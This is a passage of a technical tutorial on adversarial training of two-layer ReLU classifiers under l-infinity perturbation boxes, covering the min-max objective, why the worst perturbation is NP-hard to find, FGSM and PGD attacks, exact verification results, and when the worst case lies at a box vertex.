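# Adversarial training under l-infinity perturbations and its convex upper bounds

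## What does adversarial training minimise?

Adversarial training fits a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the classifier's answer. Ordinary training gives no such protection. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made image-recognition networks misclassify pictures by adding hardly perceptible changes, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could mislead a different network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

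Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. The OECD, summarising a report by the US standards institute NIST, lists stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs among the documented failures. The problem seems to persist, judging by the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which concerns the type of network long standard for images.

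Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst input near each training point, instead of on the point itself. Finding the worst input is a maximisation inside the minimisation that finds the best network, and neither is easy. For small networks, *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (Bai, Gautam et al., 2021) replaces the whole problem with an easier one whose optimal value is at least as high as the original's.

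### The classifier and its loss

The training set has n points. Point k has an input x_k, a list of d numbers (features) such as pixel values, and a label y_k, which is +1 or −1. The classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. The product y·f(x), called the margin, is therefore positive exactly when the prediction is right.

In a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons the score is

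f(x) = Σ_j α_j max(0, u_j·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Neuron j multiplies each feature by a weight from its list u_j and adds the products to get u_j·x. It outputs 0 if this sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. This function, max(0, ·), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For example, if u_j = (1, −1), the input (3, 1) gives an output of 2, while (1, 3) gives 0. The network then multiplies each neuron's output by another weight α_j, which can be positive or negative, and adds the results. Bai and colleagues call the same network "one-hidden-layer" because they do not count the output as a hidden layer.

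Many networks also add a constant, or bias, inside each neuron. A feature that always equals 1 has the same effect, provided that the attacker is not allowed to change it. With biases and enough neurons, a two-layer network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, though it may need very many neurons, so the limit to two layers is less restrictive than it sounds.

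A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) assigns a penalty to the score f(x) given the label y. The most direct loss counts mistakes, but it jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope for a training algorithm to follow. Training uses smoother or piecewise-linear losses instead, and three of them are common in this subject.

| Loss | Formula | Margin 2 | Margin 1 | Margin 0 | Margin −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
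| Squared | (f(x) − y)² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. The squared loss rises again for scores that overshoot the label, which suits regression, where y is a quantity to predict, better than classification. Cross-entropy falls towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 1 under the hinge and squared losses and at least log 2, about 0.69, under cross-entropy, so a bound on the loss gives a bound on the number of mistakes.

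### The perturbation box

The perturbation box around an input x, also called the l-infinity ball of radius ε, contains every input x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. For x = (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the box is a square in which the first feature ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the box has 784 dimensions and 2^784 vertices.

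A small ε can be dangerous when the input has many dimensions. For a linear score w·x, an attacker who moves each feature by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 features, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84, although no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error; under the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25, its error rose to 99%. They argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they are too nearly linear. That explanation is in doubt, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were markedly less linear along the direction of an attack than along random directions. The training objective does not depend on which account is correct.

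The best argument for the box comes from the limited precision of measurements. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned, a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than that in every pixel. The box applies this tolerance to each feature and has only one parameter, ε. It also suits tables of measurements with a known error in each column, as long as the columns share a scale. If one column is in metres and another in millimetres, using the same ε for both is arbitrary.

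The box is a much cruder model of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but can change many pixel values by far more than ε. A sticker on a road sign also falls outside the box, because it changes a few pixels by a lot. Other sets capture other attacks. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, compared the box with an l1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. For a loss that is roughly linear near the input, the worst perturbation in that ball alters only one or a few features. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the box throughout but named better notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research.

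The radius can also be too large for robustness to be possible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5 or more, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues cited this figure as evidence that the attack was too weak, and they must be right. Their experiments used ε = 0.3 for handwritten digits and ε = 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, for small colour photographs.

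### The min-max objective

With these pieces in place, adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network means choosing the weights u_j and α_j that minimise

(1/n) Σ_k max_{‖δ_k‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(f(x_k + δ_k), y_k) + (β/2) Σ_j (‖u_j‖² + α_j²).

For training point k, with the network fixed, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ_k in the box that makes the loss largest. The average of these largest losses over the n points is the robust loss. The last term penalises large weights, where ‖u_j‖² is the sum of the squared entries of u_j and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. This term does not contain δ_k, so the attacker cannot affect it. The full expression is the min-max problem, which reduces to ordinary training when ε = 0.

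The order of the minimisation and maximisation matters. The learner chooses the weights first, and the attacker then chooses the perturbations with full knowledge of those weights. If the attacker had to choose first, the learner could fit the network to the altered inputs, and the resulting loss would never be higher and would often be lower. A deployed classifier is in the harder position, because its weights are fixed and anyone who obtains a copy can search it for weaknesses.

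Each training point also has its own perturbation. Suppose the attacker can choose between two shifts, which give losses of 0.2 and 0.9 on one point and 0.7 and 0.1 on another. Applying the same shift to both points gives a total loss of at most 1.0. Choosing a shift for each point separately gives a maximum of 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6, which is the value used in the objective. Bai and colleagues write the problem with one maximum over a matrix whose rows are the n perturbations. When the loss is a sum over points, this equals the sum of the separate maxima because each row can be chosen independently.

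In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) studied linear classifiers and thought it overly conservative to let every point be at its worst at once. They preferred uncertainty sets that limit the total disturbance across the data. This is reasonable for random measurement noise, which is unlikely to affect every sample in the most harmful way. An attacker who can perturb each input separately has no such limit, so maximising the loss separately at each point is the right model for that threat.

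### Where the formulation comes from

The idea is older than modern neural networks. It belongs to robust optimisation, in which some of the data are uncertain and the analyst specifies a set of values they might take, then seeks the decision that does best under the worst of those values. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald, citing papers from 1939 and 1945. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a review of the field, warns that the robust version of a tractable problem may be computationally intractable.

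In classification, Xu and colleagues cited several earlier papers that minimised the worst-case hinge loss of a linear score. The reasons in those papers would still be familiar today. An image's class should stay the same after a slight change to the image, and spam senders rewrite their messages to get past a filter.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in 2014. They described adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error on data perturbed by an adversary, and also as a game. In practice, they minimised an equal mixture of the loss on clean inputs and the loss on inputs changed by a single gradient step, a quick approximation to the worst case. Two papers from November 2015 stated the min-max problem directly for neural networks. In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues minimised the sum over training points of the largest loss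 within a given distance of each point. Shaham and colleagues derived the same sum from robust optimisation and showed that existing training methods approximated it.

The formula for which Mądry and colleagues are now commonly cited predates their work. Their contribution was to organise the study of attacks and defences around it. They first specify which perturbations the attacker may use, then treat attacks as attempts at the inner maximisation and defences as attempts at the outer minimisation. They wrote the loss as an expectation over the data distribution, without a weight penalty. Because a learner has only a sample, the average over training points replaces the expectation. Bai and colleagues start from this average and add the penalty, which their convex reformulation needs.

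### Why the problem is not convex

A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. The perturbation box is convex, for example, but a ring is not. A function g is convex if, between any two points a and b, its graph never rises above the straight line joining its values at a and b, so that g(ta + (1 − t)b) ≤ t·g(a) + (1 − t)·g(b) for every t between 0 and 1. A function is concave if its negative is convex, so x² is convex and −x² is concave.

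When a convex function is minimised over a convex set, every local minimum is a global one, so an algorithm that can no longer go downhill has found the lowest value. Likewise, every local maximum of a concave function over a convex set is global. Neither guarantee applies to the min-max problem, because its outer minimisation is not convex and its inner maximisation is not concave.

The objective need not be convex in the weights, even with one neuron and one training point. Let x = 1, y = −1, and use the hinge loss. The weights (u, α) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both make the score zero everywhere, so the robust loss is 1 at each. At their midpoint, (1, 1), the score at 1 + δ is 1 + δ, so the worst choice is δ = ε and the robust loss is 2 + ε. The penalty is 2β at both ends and β at the midpoint. When β is below 1 + ε, the objective is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it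 is not convex. The non-convexity comes from multiplying α by u.

For a fixed network, the loss need not be concave in the perturbation. Let f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, −x), with a training point at x = 0 and label −1. The hinge loss is 1 + ε at the right end of the box, 1 + 2ε at the left end and only 1 in the middle, so it is not concave. An uphill search that starts to the right of zero stops at the right end, the lower of the two peaks. With more features and output weights of both signs, the loss can be neither convex nor concave, as with f(x) = max(0, x_1) − max(0, x_2). Bai and colleagues stress that gradient attacks are therefore not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

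### Upper and lower bounds

An upper bound on a quantity is a number that the quantity cannot exceed, and a lower bound is a number that it cannot fall below. For example, the largest value of x² for x between −3 and 3 is 9, so 10 is an upper bound on this maximum and 4 is a lower bound. The lower bound is easy to get because it is the value at x = 2. An attack similarly gives a lower bound on the maximum loss over the box, because it tries some of the perturbations and reports the largest loss it finds.

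Suppose we train a network by minimising U, an upper bound on the robust loss R that holds for all weights. If U ends at 0.08, R is at most 0.08. Under the hinge loss, a misclassified input has a loss of at least 1, so out of 1,000 training points, at most 80 can have a misclassified input anywhere in their box. The other 920 or more are safe against every perturbation in their box, including any found by future attacks. If U ends below 0.001, all 1,000 are safe. With cross-entropy, a misclassified input can have a loss as low as 0.69, so a value of 0.08 still allows up to 115 unsafe points. These guarantees hold even if training didn't find the best possible weights, because they only require the bound to hold at the weights it did find.

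Minimising a lower bound does not support that conclusion. A network on which an attack finds an average loss of 0.08 may have a robust loss of 0.08 or of 5. Training can even widen the gap, since it favours weights on which the attack fails, and an attack can fail because it searched the wrong part of the box. In the two-peaked example, if an attack tries only the right end of the box, removing the neuron that is active on the right lowers the loss it finds from 1 + ε to 1, while the true maximum stays at 1 + 2ε. Similarly, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a one-step attack with a large ε resisted that attack but had no robustness against an iterated one.

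The guarantee from an upper bound covers only the boxes around the training points, so a new input needs its own proof. The bound can also be too loose to rule out any mistakes, even if the network is robust. Under the hinge loss, this happens when U cannot be brought below 1.

Earlier convex relaxations bounded the inner maximum for given weights, but Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) point out in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* that the search for the weights remained nonconvex. Training could therefore stop at a poor local minimum of the bound, even though the bound was valid. They instead apply robust optimisation to the minimisation and the maximisation together, which makes the training problem convex.

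## Why is finding the worst perturbation hard?

The hinge and cross-entropy losses never increase as the margin grows, so the input with the lowest margin in the perturbation box solves the inner maximisation. For a training point labelled −1, that is the input with the highest score. Finding it is hard because the score function can have many peaks.

### Pieces and peaks

A neuron max(0, u_j·x) switches between off and on where u_j·x = 0. This border is a line when x has two features and a plane when it has three. In any region that no border crosses, every neuron keeps its state, so the score is a linear function f(x) = w·x, where w is the sum of α_j u_j over the neurons that are on. The network is therefore piecewise linear: its graph consists of flat pieces joined along the borders.

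Finding the maximum over one piece is a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. The difficulty is that there can be very many pieces. With m neurons, each with a bias, and d features, there can be as many as C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d), where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. For 100 neurons and two features, this is 5,051. When there are at least as many features as neurons, it is 2^m, or about 10^30 for 100 neurons.

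Extra layers can create many pieces even with a single feature. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each further pass through the same function doubles the number of pieces, so 30 layers of two neurons each produce about a billion.

A sloping flat piece has no peak in its interior, so local maxima lie on the borders between pieces or on the edge of the box. A neuron with a positive output weight bends the score upwards at its border, as in a valley. One with a negative output weight bends it downwards, which can form a ridge. Both kinds of bend occur in the following score, which has one feature that the attacker can change:

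f(x) = −0.5 + x + 4 max(0, −x − 0.2) − 3 max(0, x − 0.4).

A ReLU network can compute this exactly, because x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and a feature fixed at 1 supplies the constants. The training point is x = 0 with label −1, and ε = 1.

| x | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.7 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Hinge loss | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The classifier is right at x = 0 and at the nearby peak, x = 0.4, but wrong at the higher peak, at the left end of the box. If a score adds up one such function for each of d features, it has 2^d peaks, one for each combination of left and right peaks, and only one is the highest.

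### NP-completeness

A problem with many peaks could still be easy, since a clever method might not need to visit them. Complexity theory provides the evidence that no such method exists. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give such a method for all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

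Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one given list of linear inequalities and whose output satisfies another. Checking robustness is a case of this problem in which the first list describes the perturbation box and the second specifies a wrong answer.

The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network in three steps. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true or false values for the variables that satisfy every clause.

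1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. Each clause becomes a neuron. For "a or b or not c", the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 0 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only assignment that violates the clause, and 1 otherwise.
3. The output adds up the clause values. With n clauses, it reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

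This leaves a gap, because inputs to a network can also take values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these values by computing max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) for a very small c and requiring the result to lie between 0 and c. But the expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so that input meets the requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired this part of the proof. They also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP, which had overlooked that a satisfying input might need too many digits to write down. They instead guess whether each neuron is on or off, which leaves only a linear program to solve.

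A more compact version of the translation applies directly to the inner maximisation of a two-layer network. For each variable x_j, it adds max(0, x_j − ½) + max(0, ½ − x_j) − ½ to the sum of the clause values. This term is 0 when x_j is 0 or 1 and negative in between. Over the box with centre (½, …, ½) and radius ½, the largest score is n if the formula has a solution and less than n otherwise. Any method that always found the worst perturbation in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

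Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this result to every output threshold and every input region that contains an open set, including every perturbation box with ε > 0.

### Approximate answers

Guaranteeing even an approximate maximum, which would often be good enough, can be just as hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies the smallest change to the input that alters a network's answer, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the features (the l1 norm). It proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on this distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) shrinks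 to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. Each set becomes an input, and choosing the set means moving that input from 0 to about 1, so the l1 distance is roughly the number of chosen sets. This does not carry over to the perturbation box, which is defined by the l-infinity distance, because that distance is the same whether one input moves by a given amount or all of them do. The theorem therefore does not show how well an algorithm can approximate the worst case over a box.

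Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with two layers. Allowing a larger factor doesn't remove the hardness, because any such approximation must still return zero when the maximum is zero and a positive number when it is positive, and so must distinguish the two cases.

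They also showed that enumerating the pieces is close to the best possible method in general. For a two-layer network with n neurons and d features, enumeration takes about n^d steps, times a polynomial factor. A substantially faster method would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Enumeration is manageable with two or three features but infeasible with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

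### Hard in the worst case, often easier in practice

These theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network, but they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to check, because the proofs use networks specially built to encode logical puzzles. Even these networks can be tractable at moderate sizes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest between programs that try to check networks exactly. One test set encoded 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each with up to 100 variables, as networks with one hidden layer. Four programs solved all 100, with a time limit averaging about 100 seconds per formula.

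A small perturbation box also removes much of the difficulty. Over the box, u_j·x changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights in u_j. If u_j·x is further from zero than that, the neuron cannot change state, so there is only one case to consider for it. If 280 of a network's 300 neurons are fixed in this way, the number of possible state combinations falls from 2^300 to 2^20, about a million.

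Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks of 300 neurons each, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Although the search could ignore or discard many of the neurons, some of the original checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights, since exact verification stays hard when a little random noise is added to them. Its single author used language models heavily to explore the proof and draft the manuscript, so the argument deserves an independent check. Even if it is correct, it covers worst-case networks with added noise, and trained networks may be easier.

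### The fast gradient sign method

Most adversarial training avoids the exact problem and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. Goodfellow and colleagues' single gradient step is known as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

δ = ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x), y)).

The attacker computes the gradient once, at the original input, then adds ε to each feature with a positive gradient entry, subtracts ε from each feature with a negative entry, and leaves features with a zero entry unchanged. If the gradient is (0.3, −2, 0) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0).

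The rule comes from treating the loss as linear. If g is the gradient, the loss at x + δ is approximately ℓ(f(x), y) + g·δ. The largest value of g·δ in the box is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and the sign rule attains it. In the example, the predicted increase is 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23. When the loss is linear over the box, FGSM finds the exact maximum.

FGSM can fail badly when the box contains several pieces. In the one-feature example, the loss at x = 0 increases to the right, so FGSM moves to x = 1, where the loss is 0, lower than the 0.5 at the starting point.

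### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Despite the name, the attacker uses it to increase the loss.

1. Choose a starting perturbation δ⁰, usually at random in the box.
2. Compute the gradient g^t of the loss at the current input, x + δ^t.
3. Set δ^(t+1) = clip(δ^t + η·sign(g^t), −ε, ε), where η is the step size. Clipping replaces any entry above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε. This is the projection back into the box.
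4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times and keep the perturbation with the largest loss. With several restarts, begin again from new random points and keep the best result overall.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs PGD in its tests for 20 or 100 steps of size ε/10, with ε = 8/255. Twenty such steps are enough to cross the box of allowed perturbations.

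Starting from x = 0 in the one-feature example, PGD with steps of 0.1 climbs to the peak at 0.4 and then moves back and forth beside it. It finds a loss of 0.9 and no misclassification, although the true maximum is 2.7. If it started to the left of −0.2, it would climb to the left end and find that maximum. A uniformly random start lands there with probability 0.4, so ten restarts all miss the maximum only 0.6% of the time. With ten features of this kind, a single start must land on the correct side in all ten, which happens about once in 9,500 tries.

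Like any attack, FGSM and PGD give only a lower bound on the maximum loss, and neither shows how far that bound is below the maximum.

For each batch of training points, adversarial training runs the attack with the weights fixed, then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. If the attack has found the unique worst input, the gradient of the loss at that input with respect to the weights is also the gradient of the maximum loss, by Danskin's theorem. If it has found a lower local maximum, the update reduces the loss there but may leave the loss at the worst input unchanged or even raise it. Ten attack steps add ten gradient computations to each update, so adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much compute as ordinary training.

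The quality of the attack matters more as the box grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training with ten-step PGD and with N-FGSM, a version of FGSM that adds random noise first. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 is similar, at 23.78% with PGD training and 22.68% with N-FGSM training. At ε = 32/255, it is 4.13% with PGD training and 0.00% with N-FGSM training. This fits the reasoning behind FGSM, since a larger box is less likely to lie within one linear piece.

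### How much do attacks miss?

Mądry and colleagues offered the best-known evidence that PGD finds perturbations nearly as bad as the worst one. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the losses there were similar, with no extreme outliers. This held for normally trained and adversarially trained networks. They concluded that a network robust to PGD should also resist other attacks that rely on gradients.

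However, many restarts can give similar results that are all far from the maximum. Suppose we sum the score from the one-feature example over 784 features and maximize the sum with PGD. Each feature adds 2.2 to the score if it starts on the correct side and 0.4 otherwise. The total increase from a random start averages 878, with a standard deviation of only 25, so even 100,000 restarts would give similar results, all far below the true maximum increase of 1,725. Searching one feature at a time would find the maximum in this artificial case, but someone who saw only the consistent PGD results would have no reason to try it.

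The 2026 competition provides a better test, because exact programs can find perturbations that PGD misses. SuperSimple, an entrant whose only attack is PGD, found 33 harmful perturbations on the CIFAR-100 problems, as many as any other program. It found all 662 that exist on a set of sentence-classification problems, and 35 on TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs, where the best program found 39. The results on a set of vision-transformer problems also suggest that PGD misses few. The team behind the winning program, α,β-CROWN, designed this set and removed every image on which PGD succeeded with 1,000 restarts. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases safe, and no program found a harmful perturbation in any of the 200.

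PGD did much worse on SoundnessBench, which contains harmful perturbations deliberately hidden from it. SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. So PGD seems to be nearly accurate for networks trained in the usual ways, but it is unreliable when a network's gradient is misleading, whether by design or by accident.

Proposed defences have often made attacks fail without making the network any safer. Suppose a designer multiplies every output weight by 1,000. The classifier gives the same answers as before, but a margin of 1 becomes 1,000, and a computer rounds e^(−1000) to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so PGD never moves and the network would appear perfectly robust. Weng and colleagues noted in 2018 that stronger attacks had defeated many published defences.

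Researchers responded by standardising the tests. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified input; and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of scores that does not change when a designer rescales the output. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of almost every defence that Croce and Hein re-tested. It could still overestimate the robustness of a defence that its four attacks do not suit.

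### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy is usually compared on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. The best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.07% in a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from about 2024, which appears in *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website. The network with that score classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one for about 22% of images. Its designers trained it with 50 million additional synthetic images.

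*Auto-ART* (2026) still describes the runner-up on that list, at 70.69%, as state of the art. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares networks that reach only 27% to 64%, so it evidently leaves out the leaders. The record in late 2026 is therefore at least 71% and may be higher. All these figures are upper limits on the share of images that are truly safe, because one attack can fail on an image that another would break.

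### Exact verification and its cost

Given enough time, an exact verifier either finds a harmful perturbation or proves that none exists. The leading verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a quick upper bound on the harm possible anywhere in the box. If the bound rules out a mistake, they stop. Otherwise they pick a neuron that could be on or off, split the problem into those two cases and bound each separately. They discard the cases proved safe and keep splitting the rest. The bounds improve as more neurons are fixed, but in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

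The competition has grown from the 8 teams reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) to 13 ranked programs in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Most entrants, including the winner, ran on a cloud machine with one graphics processor.

| Problem set | Network parameters | Input features | Average time limit | Solved by best program |
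|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 30 seconds | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 89% |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes | 100% |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGGNet16 set includes problems where the attacker can change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons fixed. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images that a quick bound can settle, so the 80% refers to the harder cases.

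Exact programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once. Rounding is one source of error, because a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the rounded arithmetic that the network uses.

Time remains the main obstacle, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. For six such image classifiers, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. Those failed checks alone would take almost 35 days if run one after another. For one network, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 14% of the checks.

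Using an exact verifier inside adversarial training would take far more computation, because the verifier would have to run on every training point in each pass through the data. At 100 seconds per image, a single pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 58 days on one machine, and training usually needs many passes. A yes-or-no check also doesn't provide the perturbation with the largest loss, which the inner maximisation requires.

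## When does the worst perturbation lie at a vertex of the box?

The worst perturbation lies at a vertex of the box whenever the loss is a convex function of the perturbation. The inner maximisation then becomes a search over 2^d vertices instead of infinitely many inputs. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but ReLU networks in general do not.

### The vertex rule

A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a vertex. The proof takes three steps.

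1. Every point p in the box is a weighted average of the vertices v_1, …, v_N, where N = 2^d. That is, p = Σ_i λ_i v_i, where the weights λ_i are at least 0 and add up to 1.
2. For a convex function g, the value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the values, so g(p) ≤ Σ_i λ_i g(v_i).
3. A weighted average of numbers cannot exceed the largest of them, so g(p) is at most the largest g(v_i).

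The weights in step 1 come from treating each feature separately. Suppose the first feature runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the second runs from 0.1 to 0.3, and p = (0.45, 0.25). The first feature of p is a quarter of the way up its range, so the low end gets weight 0.75 and the high end 0.25. The second is three quarters of the way up, so the low end gets 0.25 and the high end 0.75. Each vertex's weight is the product of the weights of its two coordinates: 0.1875 for (0.4, 0.1), 0.5625 for (0.4, 0.3), 0.0625 for (0.6, 0.1) and 0.1875 for (0.6, 0.3).

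The rule guarantees that some vertex of the box attains the maximum, but other points can attain it too. For example, a constant function has its maximum everywhere. The same proof works for any shape whose points are all weighted averages of finitely many corners, such as a triangle or an l1 ball.

### Linear scores

For a linear score f(x) = w·x, the hinge, squared and cross-entropy losses are all convex in the perturbation, so the rule applies. There is no need to list the vertices, because each feature contributes to the score independently of the others. Applied to the margin y(w·x), the sign rule behind FGSM is therefore exact:

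δ = −ε · y · sign(w).

Writing ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the absolute weights, the worst margin is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁.

Let w = (1, −0.5, 0.25), x = (1, 0.4, 0.8), y = +1 and ε = 0.2. The margin at x is 1 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0, and ‖w‖₁ = 1.75, so the worst margin is 1.0 − 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.65 and the worst hinge loss is 0.35. The perturbation that causes it is (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2), which moves the input to (0.8, 0.6, 0.6). The margins at the eight vertices of the box range from 0.65 to 1.35 in steps of 0.1, and subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the margin at x gives the lowest without computing the other seven.

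The squared loss penalizes scores that are too high as well as too low, so the attacker pushes the score further from the label in whichever direction it already errs. The worst loss is therefore (|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖₁)². In the example, the score equals the label at x, so the worst squared loss is 0.35², or about 0.12.

Other limits on the perturbation lead to similar formulas. If the attacker may change the input by at most ε in Euclidean length, the worst drop in the margin is ε times the Euclidean length of w. If the sum of the absolute changes is at most ε, the attacker can cause the worst drop by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and the drop is ε times that absolute weight.

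The closed form also removes the maximisation from training. With the hinge loss, the robust loss of a linear classifier is

(1/n) Σ_k max(0, 1 − y_k(w·x_k) + ε‖w‖₁).

This function is convex in w, so an algorithm can find its global minimum. Training a linear classifier therefore avoids the difficulties of the min-max problem for networks. Bai and colleagues' convex program for two-layer networks relies on the same closed form.

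### Why the rule fails for ReLU networks

A single feature is enough for a counterexample. Let f(x) = |x| − 0.5, which a ReLU network can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x) − 0.5. With training point x = 0.2 and ε = 0.5, the box is the interval from −0.3 to 0.7, and its vertices are the two endpoints.

| x | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hinge loss if the label is +1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
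| Hinge loss if the label is −1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

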